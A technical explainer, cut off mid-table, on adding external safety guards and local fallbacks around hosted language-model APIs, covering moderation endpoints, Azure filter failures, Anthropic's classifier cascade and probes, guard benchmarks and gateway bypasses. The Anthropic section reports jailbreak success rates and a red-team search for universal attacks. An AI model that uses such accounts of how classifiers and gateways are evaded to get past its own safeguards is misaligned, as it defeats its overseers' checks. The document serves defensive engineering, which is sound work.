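# External Safety Guards for Language Model APIs, with Local Fallbacks

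## What an external safety guard does, and what can fail around it

An external safety guard is software that an application's developer puts between the application's users and a language model. Another company, the provider, runs the model and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface, a fixed way for one program to call another). The guard checks both the text sent to the model and the text it returns for content the developer does not want to pass on, such as threats, instructions for a crime or, in a shop's chatbot, medical advice. The provider's own safety measures, which include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and replies, and watching accounts for abuse, are called provider-side moderation.

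Each test inside the guard is called a check. A check can be a rule, such as a list of forbidden words; a guard model, which is a model trained or instructed to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy; or a call to a hosted moderation endpoint, which is an API that judges a text and leaves the developer to act on the result. Each check returns a verdict of allow, block or unsure, with a category and a score if the check produces them.

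### The path of one message

When a customer types a question into a chat window, the application runs the input check before forwarding the message. If the verdict is block, the customer sees a refusal that the developer wrote in advance, and the model never receives the message. If the verdict is allow, the application sends the message to the provider, and the output check runs on the model's reply before the customer sees it. The output check is needed because an innocent-looking message can still lead to a bad reply.

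*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as Uber runs it for its customer-facing agents, which are language models that can also use tools and take actions. Both of Uber's checks must finish before the next step starts, so the time they take adds to the customer's wait. The output check covers only the final reply, and blocking that reply does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as cancelling a booking.

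### Why add a guard to a model that already refuses

Refusal training works most of the time, but it can't guarantee that a model will always refuse when it should. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that the training examples cover a small sample of an effectively unlimited range of conversations, so the assurance they give is statistical. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, add that separate classifiers are put in front of trained models because those models remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

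For many companies, the more important reason to add a guard is probably that the provider does not know what the product is for. A ride-booking assistant should not answer a question about a rash, but a general-purpose model has no reason to refuse such a harmless question. Pal and colleagues built their guard around descriptions of what each agent should and should not handle, and compared it with a generic guard that used a language model. Detection of off-topic requests rose from 57.3% to 93.5%, and the share of requests wrongly approved fell from 25.0% to 4.7%. They also built the benchmark with this kind of request in mind, so the difference may not be the same for other products.

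A developer can also change a guard in an afternoon, but nobody can change a provider's model that quickly. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) argues that a simple rule can enforce a ban on particular terms every time, though it will miss harm that depends on meaning. A second layer helps when the first one fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this strategy, defence-in-depth, as multiple layers of independent safeguards. Two safeguards from the same provider are not fully independent, because they can go down together.

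A guard turns away some customers who did nothing wrong, adds delay, and is one more thing that can break. Ramnauth and colleagues add that classifiers of this kind are limited to a fixed list of categories and a finite set of examples. Their larger objection is that guards mostly check messages one at a time and so can miss harm that builds up over a conversation in which every message looks acceptable. Han and colleagues doubt that a well-trained commercial model will produce much toxic text, so they use their output check to look for invented facts instead. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary customers but weaker when someone is trying to get a toxic reply.

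### What makes a guard lightweight

"Lightweight" has no agreed meaning. Han and colleagues call their filter for malicious links lightweight because it needs no model call, but it takes 1.06 seconds per query. For a chat application, a more useful standard is a guard that has few components, adds tens of milliseconds of delay, and runs without a large GPU (the kind of processor that usually runs language models).

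A guard model's delay depends at least as much on how it produces its verdict as on its size. Many guard models are decoders, which write the verdict piece by piece, as a chatbot writes a reply. An encoder reads the whole text once and scores each category. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) timed an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against a decoder with 8 billion on the same data-centre GPU. The encoder took 26 to 73 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text, and the decoder took 423 to 486. Their accuracy on harmful prompts differed by about one point on a 100-point scale. The encoder did much worse, 74.3 against 92.1, on a test of replies that includes harmless ones resembling harmful ones, and wrongly flagging such harmless replies annoys people using a customer chatbot.

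A guard can also run without a GPU. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a check that runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) and takes 39 milliseconds on average. The check combines pattern rules, comparison with stored examples and a decision-tree model. In a live test, it handled 123 of 130 queries alone. The other seven went on to a model that needs more computation and runs on a specialised chip, and each took 89 milliseconds in total.

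A small model can still be slow. In *Some (too-)simple tricks for running a generative classifier (on CPU)*, Lu (2026) ran a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters on sixteen cores of a server CPU, following the model's own documentation, and each text took 2,148 milliseconds. Most of that time was spent generating a line of text, although the verdict was already available at the first step. Reading the verdict at that step, along with two smaller changes and a faster runtime, cut the time to 253 milliseconds without changing any verdicts. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cut it further to 129 milliseconds, but one 8-bit version gave a different verdict on about 2% of texts, all of them borderline.

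### A short history

The first widely used hosted check, Perspective API, predates these chatbots. A Google team released it in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity, and by 2021 Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to the news site OODA Loop. In August 2022 OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint, which was free for text generated by OpenAI's own API (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). A later version, announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, also handles images. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model that developers could download and run themselves. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that the existing services made poor guards for chatbots because none treated a user's message and an assistant's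 reply as different tasks, each enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not retrain them, having access only through an API. They also considered the small models behind those services a weakness, and built Llama Guard on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Some later work has returned to smaller models. The Qwen3Guard family of 2025 includes the 0.6-billion-parameter model that Lu tested, and in 2026 both Zaratiana and colleagues and Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, argued for encoders with under half a billion parameters. Perspective API is due to close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

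### A chatbot with 100,000 requests a day

For example, an online shop might run a customer chatbot that handles 100,000 requests a day. The chatbot calls one provider's model and sends messages and replies to the same provider's hosted moderation endpoint. The shop also keeps a small guard model on its own server as a local fallback, which takes over when the hosted check fails.

The load averages a little over one request per second, or 2.3 checks per second if the guard tests both the message and the reply. At Lu's 129 milliseconds per text, one server checking texts one at a time can handle nearly eight per second. That is enough for the average load but not for four times that, which a shop may well see on a busy evening.

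Judging whether such a guard is any good takes four measures, and all of them come from counting. Suppose that 1% of the day's requests are harmful and that the input check produces these results:

| | Check flags it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the check catches: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags: 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 800 out of 2,780, or 29%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and is high only when both are:

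F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the shop this comes to 0.42. (Papers often multiply it by 100.)

Even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, seven flags in ten land on customers who asked nothing wrong, because these customers far outnumber those who send harmful texts. For the same reason, a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to how the check will perform in the shop. If half the texts were harmful, as in some test sets, the check would have an F1 score of 0.88 with the same recall and false-positive rate.

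So the share of harmful traffic matters, but it is hard to know in advance. In Chu and colleagues' final set of Taiwanese prompts, 7.18% are unsafe, but most of those come from a bulletin board or from a language model asked to write them. Annotators confirmed 48 unsafe prompts, about 0.2%, among 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chat assistant. They read only the 930 that an automated screen had picked out, so the true figure may be higher. The shop's 1% is a guess and may be high.

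Recall and the false-positive rate also rise and fall together. Most checks give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer harmless texts are flagged but more harmful ones are missed. Na's encoder averaged an F1 of 82.9 out of 100 on public benchmarks, but it caught just 44.8% of harmful texts when the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones.

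### Four failures

An alert that reads "provider unreachable" can stand for four different faults, one of which is not the provider's at all.

1. The moderation endpoint is down and the model is up. The chatbot goes on answering, but the shop loses the hosted verdicts on what customers write and on what the model replies.
2. The model is down and the moderation endpoint is up. The shop loses its answers, and its safety checks still work.
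3. Both are down. The shop loses answers and hosted verdicts together, and the local guard has incoming messages to check but no replies.
4. The local guard is down. The shop loses its fallback, plus any rules of its own that ran only on that server.

The first is the dangerous one because nothing changes for the customer. In an hour, about 4,200 requests reach the guard without a hosted verdict. At the shop's assumed rate, about 42 of them are harmful, and a hosted check with 80% recall would have stopped about 33. Unless the local guard can supply a verdict, the code has to either let each request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). The model's refusal training still applies, since it is part of the model. An application whose only hosted check is Perspective enters this state permanently on 1 January 2027, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

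This failure can also occur in a call that appears to succeed. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores in the same call as the reply. If the moderation step cannot finish, the model still writes its reply, and the scores field contains an error instead. The message and the reply have separate moderation fields, so one may contain scores while the other contains an error. Code that checks only whether the call succeeded will pass an unmoderated reply to the customer, so OpenAI's guide tells developers to check the result's type before reading any scores.

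When the model is down, as in the second and third failures, there is no reply that could do harm. That changes if the developer switches to another company's model to keep the service running, since that model may refuse different things. In the third failure, the local guard would then be the shop's only check on that model's replies. The third failure can also happen while the provider is running normally. The shop probably reaches the model and the endpoint through one account and one network connection, so an expired key or a broken connection would cut off both.

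If the local guard runs only when the external guard's endpoint is down, its failure may go unnoticed for weeks. If the endpoint then goes down too, only the provider's own moderation screens customers' conversations with the model.

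## Working out what the provider's own moderation already covers

Refusal training, filters built into the API, account monitoring and hosted moderation endpoints each catch some kinds of harm and miss others. A developer who knows what each covers can avoid building the same check twice and find the harms that nobody is checking for.

### Refusal training

A provider trains a model to refuse by showing it many harmful requests paired with suitable replies, then rewarding it for declining similar ones. Because refusal is built into the model, it adds no delay and is available whenever the model is. But it doesn't produce a separate verdict. A refusal usually reaches the application as ordinary text, with the same success code as an answer, so anyone who wants to count refusals has to recognise them by their wording.

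Refusal training is much weaker against people who set out to defeat it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded against a Claude model that had no protection beyond its training. Ordinary customers don't write such prompts, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a shop's chatbot will misbehave. This weakness is why Anthropic put classifiers around its Claude models.

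### Hosted moderation endpoints

OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts text and images of up to 20 MB, but not audio. It is free, within rate limits that OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* mentions. OpenAI based its current moderation model on GPT-4o. For each input, the endpoint returns an overall flag, and then a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Six of them apply to both text and images:

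- self-harm, intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm
- sexual content
- violence and graphic violence

The other seven apply only to text:

- harassment and threatening harassment
- hate and threatening hate
- advice on committing illicit acts, with a separate category for advice that involves violence or weapons
- sexual content involving minors

If a developer sends an image without text, all seven text-only categories score 0, which looks like a clean result. A separate field lists the kinds of input behind each score. OpenAI's *Moderation* gives a sample verdict for a frame from a war film. Violence scores 0.86, and the field shows that the score comes from the image. Hate scores almost 0, but its list is empty because the model did not assess the image for hate. A guard that handles images should check this field before treating a low score as an "allow".

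Developers who request the scores in the same call as the reply face two more limits. If the application streams the reply, showing the words as the model produces them, the scores arrive only after the reply is finished, when the customer has already read it. OpenAI also moderates the arguments the model passes to a tool and the results that come back, where these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions. This matters if someone other than the developer supplies the descriptions.

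OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that a refusal can trigger a flag by discussing the harmful request. A guard that blocks on every flag would then replace a good refusal with a canned one. This does little damage, but it makes the conversations look worse in the logs than they were.

The list has no category for medical advice, leaked personal data, attempts to override the application's instructions, or a promise of a refund that the shop never offered, and the developer can't add one. OpenAI also plans to keep replacing the model behind the endpoint, which can change scores after the developer has set a threshold.

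### Microsoft's built-in filter

Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its Azure cloud, with a filter built into the API. The filter uses classification models to check both the prompt and the reply, and it blocks what it catches without any code from the developer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). By default, the filter blocks content rated medium or high and allows content rated low, according to a code example in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*.

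Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm is a message from someone who has recently lost a friend to suicide, has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Under the default setting, that message goes to the model. Sending it on is probably better than showing an error page, but a shop may well prefer to hand the conversation to a member of staff. If the developer enables annotations, the API returns the severity level for every category, including levels that the filter does not block, so the external guard can apply its own rule to "self-harm, low", such as handing the conversation to staff.

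Microsoft trained and tested the four classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells developers to run their own tests in every case. The filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If a shop transcribes phone calls with Whisper, the transcript is not checked until the shop sends it to another model.

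Several optional classifiers cover things that OpenAI's endpoint leaves out. One detects attempts by a user to override the application's rules, and another detects instructions that a third party has hidden in a document. The second works only if the developer marks off the documents inside the prompt. Others check for personal data in replies, known copyrighted text and code, and statements that the supplied documents do not support. This last check runs only on streamed replies and in four regions. A developer can set an optional classifier to block or only to report.

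The filter's result can reach the application in four ways:

| What happened | Status code | How the response shows it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | An error with the code `content_filter` |
| The filter blocked the reply | 200 | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` |
| The filter found nothing to block | 200 | `finish_reason` is `stop` or `length` |
| The filter did not run or finish | 200 | `finish_reason` looks normal, but `content_filter_results` contains an error, `content_filter_error` |

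The last row is the one to design for. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, it fails open, meaning Microsoft completes the request without filtering. The status code and the reason given for stopping are the same as for a normal reply, so code that checks only those two will treat the reply as filtered. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object, and a developer who would rather fail closed has to write that step into the external guard.

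Application code can also mishandle the case in the first row. A blocked prompt comes back as a failed API call, and an application that treats every failed call as an outage might send the same prompt to a backup model at another company. The guard should check the error code before treating the provider as down.

With streaming, Microsoft sends each segment of the reply as it is completed and stops when the filter finds something to block. A customer may therefore have read part of a reply before the filter cuts it off.

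### Account monitoring

Microsoft also monitors for content and behaviour that suggest a breach of its terms, and OpenAI does something similar. This monitoring spans many requests and doesn't give the developer a verdict on any single message. The provider also treats the whole shop as one account, so it may act against the shop if a few customers use the chatbot to look for illegal material.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a partial remedy. With each request, the developer sends a safety identifier, a fixed string that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then trace abuse to that user, which makes one person's misuse less likely to disrupt access for everyone else. OpenAI suggests creating the identifier by hashing the user's email address or username, which converts it into a code that does not reveal the original.

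OpenAI reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, and immediately bans the accounts involved, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. An external guard that stops such requests before they reach the provider also protects the shop's access to the model.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the model's internal state

Anthropic's filter is narrower than Microsoft's, and Anthropic has tested it much harder in public. The filter is meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls its classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. The first version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, and cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

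*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) details a redesign that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic made three changes after testers found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful when read alone.

The first change was to replace the two classifiers with a single one that reads the reply together with the prompt. It checks the reply in small batches while the model is still writing. The success rate per attack attempt fell by more than half, but compute use rose by 50%.

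Anthropic then split the work into a cascade to reduce the cost. The first classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a better classifier that costs three times as much to run. The first classifier can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with other engineering improvements, the cascade cut the system's cost by a factor of 5.4. Developers can build similar cascades.

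The third change replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds the results up, and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. During training, Anthropic averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not make the probe flag a whole conversation.

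The probe adds very little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe also makes different mistakes from an external classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. The verdict on those exchanges depends on a weighted sum of the probe's and the classifier's scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

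Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first version. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first version. At 0.05%, the shop's chatbot would lose about 50 of its 100,000 daily requests. The redesign accounts for only part of the drop in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs directly, the older one refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without probes refused 0.036%. The probes greatly reduced the computation needed and may have made the system more robust, but they did not reduce refusals.

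Red-teamers invited by Anthropic to attack the system spent over 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They looked for a universal attack, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all eight of their questions about weapons, and found none. Only one attack worked on more than five of the eight. Two and five attacks did so against the two intermediate designs, but the numbers of attempts differed and these counts are too small to rank the three designs reliably. The results also call for caution because the red-teamers found no universal attack on the intermediate cascade either, yet experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

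An external guard can't use this kind of probe because the API returns text and the activations stay on the provider's servers. Even if a provider released them, the developer would have to train a new probe for each new model, since a probe's weights fit only one model's activations. A developer who runs an open model on their own hardware has the activations and could train a probe. Everyone else can still copy the first change by giving their output check the customer's message along with the reply.

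### How hosted and open guards compare on the same texts

Two groups of researchers have tested hosted endpoints and downloadable guard models on the same texts, and in both cases the details of the test explain much of the result.

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a test for the languages of Singapore. Most of them work for GovTech, the government's technology agency. They began with comments from local web forums in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They turned some of these into chatbot requests and used language models to write more examples that existing guards misjudged. Three language models, first compared with six human experts on 50 examples, labelled each text by majority vote. Another language model then translated all 1,341 texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

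With default settings, the 13 guards had average F1 scores from 21.5 to 82.3 across the four languages (multiplied by 100). The two best were open models, Qwen3Guard (82.3) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (81.7). Google's Model Armor scored 69.5, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety 66.2, OpenAI's endpoint 51.1, Perspective API 28.4 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 21.5. Amazon's guard scored 66.5 in Singlish but less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil. The Azure result is more widely relevant than the others because Microsoft's built-in filter uses the same service.

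The researchers also scored each category separately. These are some of the F1 scores for Singlish, where "none" means that the guard has no matching category:

| Guard | Discriminatory remarks | Insults | Physical violence | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 48.5 | 51.7 | 57.9 | 14.1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 24.4 | 44.0 | 65.2 | 1.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 56.0 | 40.7 | none | 21.8 |
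| Perspective API | 16.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | none |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7 | 1.3 | 59.5 | 40.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 60.1 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 35.5 |

The gaps in this table are probably more useful to a developer than the ranking. Azure scores 1.6 on illegal activities because none of its four categories covers nonviolent crimes such as fraud. Llama Guard 3 almost never catches insults because the closest category in its policy is defamation. Neither Model Armor nor Perspective has a category for self-harm. OpenAI's low score on illegal activities may be partly due to its definition, which covers advice on how to commit a crime, whereas RabakBench also includes people offering to buy or sell illegal goods.

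The ranking partly reflects how the guards were tested. The researchers generated their hardest examples by attacking five guards, including OpenAI's, Amazon's, Azure's and Llama Guard 3, which puts those four at a disadvantage against Google's and Qwen's. gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because it applies whatever policy the user writes, and the researchers gave it RabakBench's own categories. For Qwen3Guard, they counted the middle verdict, "controversial", as a flag, which raises recall.

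The mix of texts matters even more. About 77% of the texts in RabakBench are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every text would have a precision of 77%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 87, which is higher than the average of any guard in the test. The scores therefore rise when a guard catches more harm but barely fall when it raises false alarms, which made up seven in ten of the shop's flags. Poor translation may also explain some of the poor Tamil results, since human raters gave the machine translations 2.5 out of 5, against 3.3 for the reference translations.

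Chua and colleagues worry about false alarms, noting that Singlish speakers often talk about jumping onto the railway tracks to express annoyance and that most guards flag the phrase as self-harm. But their own instructions to their labelling models include a sentence with the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. If the people who wrote the test could not distinguish annoyance from suicidal thoughts here, a general-purpose guard is unlikely to do so.

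Even so, the test gives good reason to doubt that a guard's English results will carry over to other languages. WildGuard, an open guard model, averaged 86.1 on standard English benchmarks but 47.3 on RabakBench, and its Tamil score of 2.3 is too low to be explained by a different mix of texts.

The other test, *GuardEval*, comes from Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) at Fordham University in New York and two universities in Qatar. They merged existing datasets into one collection with 106 categories, from sexism to jailbreaks, and then trained their own guard model, GGuard, on it. On prompts, GGuard had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.832, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.61 for Llama Guard. On replies, GGuard scored 0.794 and the other two scored below 0.60.

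GGuard was trained on data from the same collection as the test, with the same labels, and the other two were not. The result is therefore weak evidence that GGuard is the better guard in general. It more strongly suggests that training on texts and labels like those in the test makes a large difference, which favours open models because developers can tune them to their own traffic and policy.

### Detecting images of child sexual abuse

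Large providers and specialist organisations have almost all the advantage in detecting images of child sexual abuse. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* a classifier that detects these images, including ones that nobody has reported before. A developer sends an image to OpenAI's API and gets scores back. The classifier can't be downloaded, so it can't be part of a local fallback. The API also doesn't return the scores in the same call as a model's reply, so an application has to make a separate request for each image.

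The classifier is free, but only for organisations that OpenAI approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the main condition is that an applicant must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit. ROOST makes a free tool for doing both.

Developers can hardly build this check themselves, because they can't lawfully collect the examples. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing such images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center. A developer without such a partner could not measure or improve a homemade classifier's recall.

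OpenAI estimates that the new classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would roughly halve the number of images human reviewers have to check. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the classifier caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. No other maker of such classifiers publishes comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the alternatives are better.

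A developer can do more about images that are already known to investigators. OpenAI recommends perceptual hash matching, which turns each uploaded image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The match still works if someone resizes or compresses the file, and the developer never needs to hold the abuse images themselves. OpenAI's moderation endpoint can't replace this matching, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send it suspected abuse images. For the shop, whose customers might upload photos of damaged parcels, the simplest protection could be to leave image uploads out of the chatbot.

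### Dividing the work

| | Provider-side moderation | External guard |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the policy | The provider, for all its customers; Microsoft lets developers adjust the filter on some models | The developer, for one application |
| Information available | The model's activations and patterns of abuse across many customers | Who the user is, where a retrieved document came from, and what a tool call would do |
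| Who can switch it off | Only the provider, for refusal training and account monitoring; sometimes the developer, for a filter | The developer |
| Privacy | The provider receives the text in any case; Microsoft stores none of it for filtering | Local checks send nothing out; a hosted check sends the text to whoever runs it |
| Cost | Usually part of the price of the model | A server and staff time for local checks; OpenAI's endpoint is free |
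| Dependence on the network | None beyond the call to the model | None for local checks; a hosted check needs a working connection to its service |

Relying on the provider makes the most sense for harms that are rare, severe and the same for everybody. A company that builds its own classifier for nerve agents, for example, will almost certainly end up with a worse one than the provider's. Anthropic can pay for 1,700 hours of attacks on a filter for weapons questions, and it can read model activations that customers can't see. A provider can also notice that fifty accounts at different companies are sending variations of the same prompt, while each company would see only one odd message.

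The external guard's main advantage is its access to information about the application. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot to refund order 5512, and the model prepares a call to the refund tool. The provider receives the text of that call, which fits no harm category, but the shop's own code can check whether order 5512 belongs to the logged-in customer. Similarly, the provider receives a retrieved document as part of the prompt but cannot tell that it is an internal price list that customers should not read.

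Running its own guard also gives the shop more control. A provider sets one policy for thousands of customers and can change it without asking them. The shop's guard stays the same when the shop moves to another provider, and it can remove card numbers from a message before the message leaves the shop's systems. However, nobody at the shop can switch off the model's refusal training, while a developer can easily switch off an external guard, perhaps to fix slow responses one evening, and forget to turn it back on.

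For the shop, these jobs are left to the external guard:

- blocking content that is harmless in general but wrong for a shop, such as medical advice
- checking each tool call and each retrieved document against the customer's identity
- covering languages and categories that the provider's filter handles badly or not at all, such as questions about fraud on Azure
- acting on verdicts that the provider only reports, such as low-severity self-harm
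- confirming on every response that the provider's filter ran

The last job takes only a few lines of code, and on Microsoft's API it is the only way the shop can learn that a reply went out unfiltered.

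## Placing the checks in the path of a request

The code for these jobs can run in a library, a gateway, or a separate process. A library runs inside the application, which calls its functions directly. A gateway is a server that relays the company's model calls to the provider. A separate process runs beside the application, usually on the same machine, and returns a verdict on each text the application sends it.

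| | Library | Gateway | Separate process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Everything the application knows, including who is logged in | Calls from every application behind it, but only what each call contains | Whatever the application sends it |
| Who can go around it | Any code that doesn't call the library | Anyone with a key that works at the provider | Any code that doesn't call the process |
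| What breaks when it stops | Often the whole application, because they share a process | Model access for every application behind it | Only the checks, if the application can carry on without a verdict |

A library is the easiest to start with and needs no network call, but every application needs its own copy, and each must be released again when the policy changes. *Trust The Typical* (2026) builds the guard into the software that runs the model, which brings the delay below a millisecond. Customers who reach the model over an API can't use this approach because they can't install anything in that software.

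*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal runs for more than 12,000 developers. In a test with a simulated model, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. The test covered authentication and routing, so any content check would add further delay. If the service that makes the gateway's access decisions goes down, the gateway rejects every request, but a failure in metrics collection doesn't affect traffic. The gateway also holds the credentials for every provider, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

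A local guard model needs a lot of memory, so it suits a separate process. Several copies of the application can then share one copy of the model, and a crash in the model doesn't crash the chatbot. The shop could sensibly keep rules that depend on the customer's identity in the application and run the guard model in its own process. A gateway becomes worthwhile once a second application starts calling the model.

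### Closing the way around a gateway

Suppose the shop has put a gateway in front of its chatbot. The shop also has a nightly job, written a year earlier, that asks the model to draft replies to customer reviews and then posts them. The job has its own provider key, so its calls go straight to the provider, and the shop's guard checks neither the reviews nor the replies. The gateway's dashboard shows no problem because it counts only the calls that pass through the gateway.

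Lyzr's *How to detect LLM calls that bypass your AI gateway* (2026) attributes most bypasses to convenience. Some code is older than the gateway, and some developers copy a tutorial that calls the provider directly. Others route around the gateway during an outage and never undo the change.

The best remedy is to take the provider's key away from applications and keep it only at the gateway. Each application instead gets an internal credential that works only at the gateway. PayPal does this for its main model API, so a credential that leaks from an application's configuration doesn't work at the provider. Lyzr, which sells software for managing AI agents, recommends doing this before writing any network rules, because a revoked key also fails on a laptop outside the company's network.

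Some providers can also refuse direct calls. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes a feature that rejects requests from internet addresses not on the customer's list, even if the key is valid. The check uses the address from which traffic leaves the company's network, so if the nightly job and the gateway share that address, the job's direct calls still get through. A list set for one project replaces the organisation's list, so a broader project list can allow direct calls again. The bank Lombard Odier combines a fixed outgoing address with internal network rules that let only the gateway reach AI services, according to its gateway supplier, Kong.

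Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, can reject any call that does not name a particular guardrail (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). This ensures that Amazon's guard runs on the calls Bedrock accepts, but it does not ensure that the developer's own guard runs.

A call can also go through the gateway and still miss the guard. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can run guards from many suppliers. LiteLLM's *XecGuard* lists `default_on` as false for one of them, a hosted service, so that guard runs only when a request names it. A developer who forgets to name it gets a normal reply and no warning.

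AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends testing that no background path can reach the model directly. The shop could send a request straight to the model from the nightly job's machine, using the job's old key, and the request should be refused. The shop should also compare the provider's list of active keys with the keys the gateway holds. Lyzr says this comparison takes minutes, and it can turn up forgotten keys.

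### Input checks before or beside the model call

Instead of running the input check before the model call, the application can send the message to the check and the model at the same time and hold the reply until the verdict arrives. If the check takes time c and the model takes time m to start its reply, the waits are:

before the call: c + m

beside the call: the larger of c and m

A check that runs while the model writes adds no delay if it finishes before the reply does. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran three guards on a second GPU while a model wrote replies of 200 tokens, and each verdict was ready before the reply was complete. That result applies to a chatbot that shows the whole reply at once. If the chatbot streams its reply, the verdict has to be ready before the first words appear, which leaves much less time.

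Running the check alongside the model call has other drawbacks. By the time the check blocks a message, the provider already has it, and a harmful message may count against the shop's account. The shop may also pay for replies it throws away, and the check in the earlier example flagged 2,780 requests a day. If the model can use tools, the application must also hold any tool calls until the verdict arrives, or a refund could go through first.

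A check that changes the text, such as one that removes card numbers, has to run before the model call. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* warns that edits made by a check running alongside the call may come too late to reach the outgoing request. PayPal's gateway can replace a sensitive value with a realistic substitute in the same format, so the model can still work with the text, and then put the original back in the reply. The shop can run a rule like this before the call, since it takes very little time, and run the slower moderation check alongside the call.

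### Output checks and streaming

If the chatbot streams its replies, an output check must either delay the text or let some of it appear unchecked. Suppose that the model writes 50 tokens a second, a reply is 300 tokens long, and a hosted check takes 200 milliseconds including the network. (The shop should replace the last figure with its own measurement.) Counting from the moment the model starts writing, the options compare like this:

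| Design | First words appear after | Most unchecked text the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply, then show it | 6.2 seconds | None |
| Check every 100 tokens, then show them | 2.2 seconds | None |
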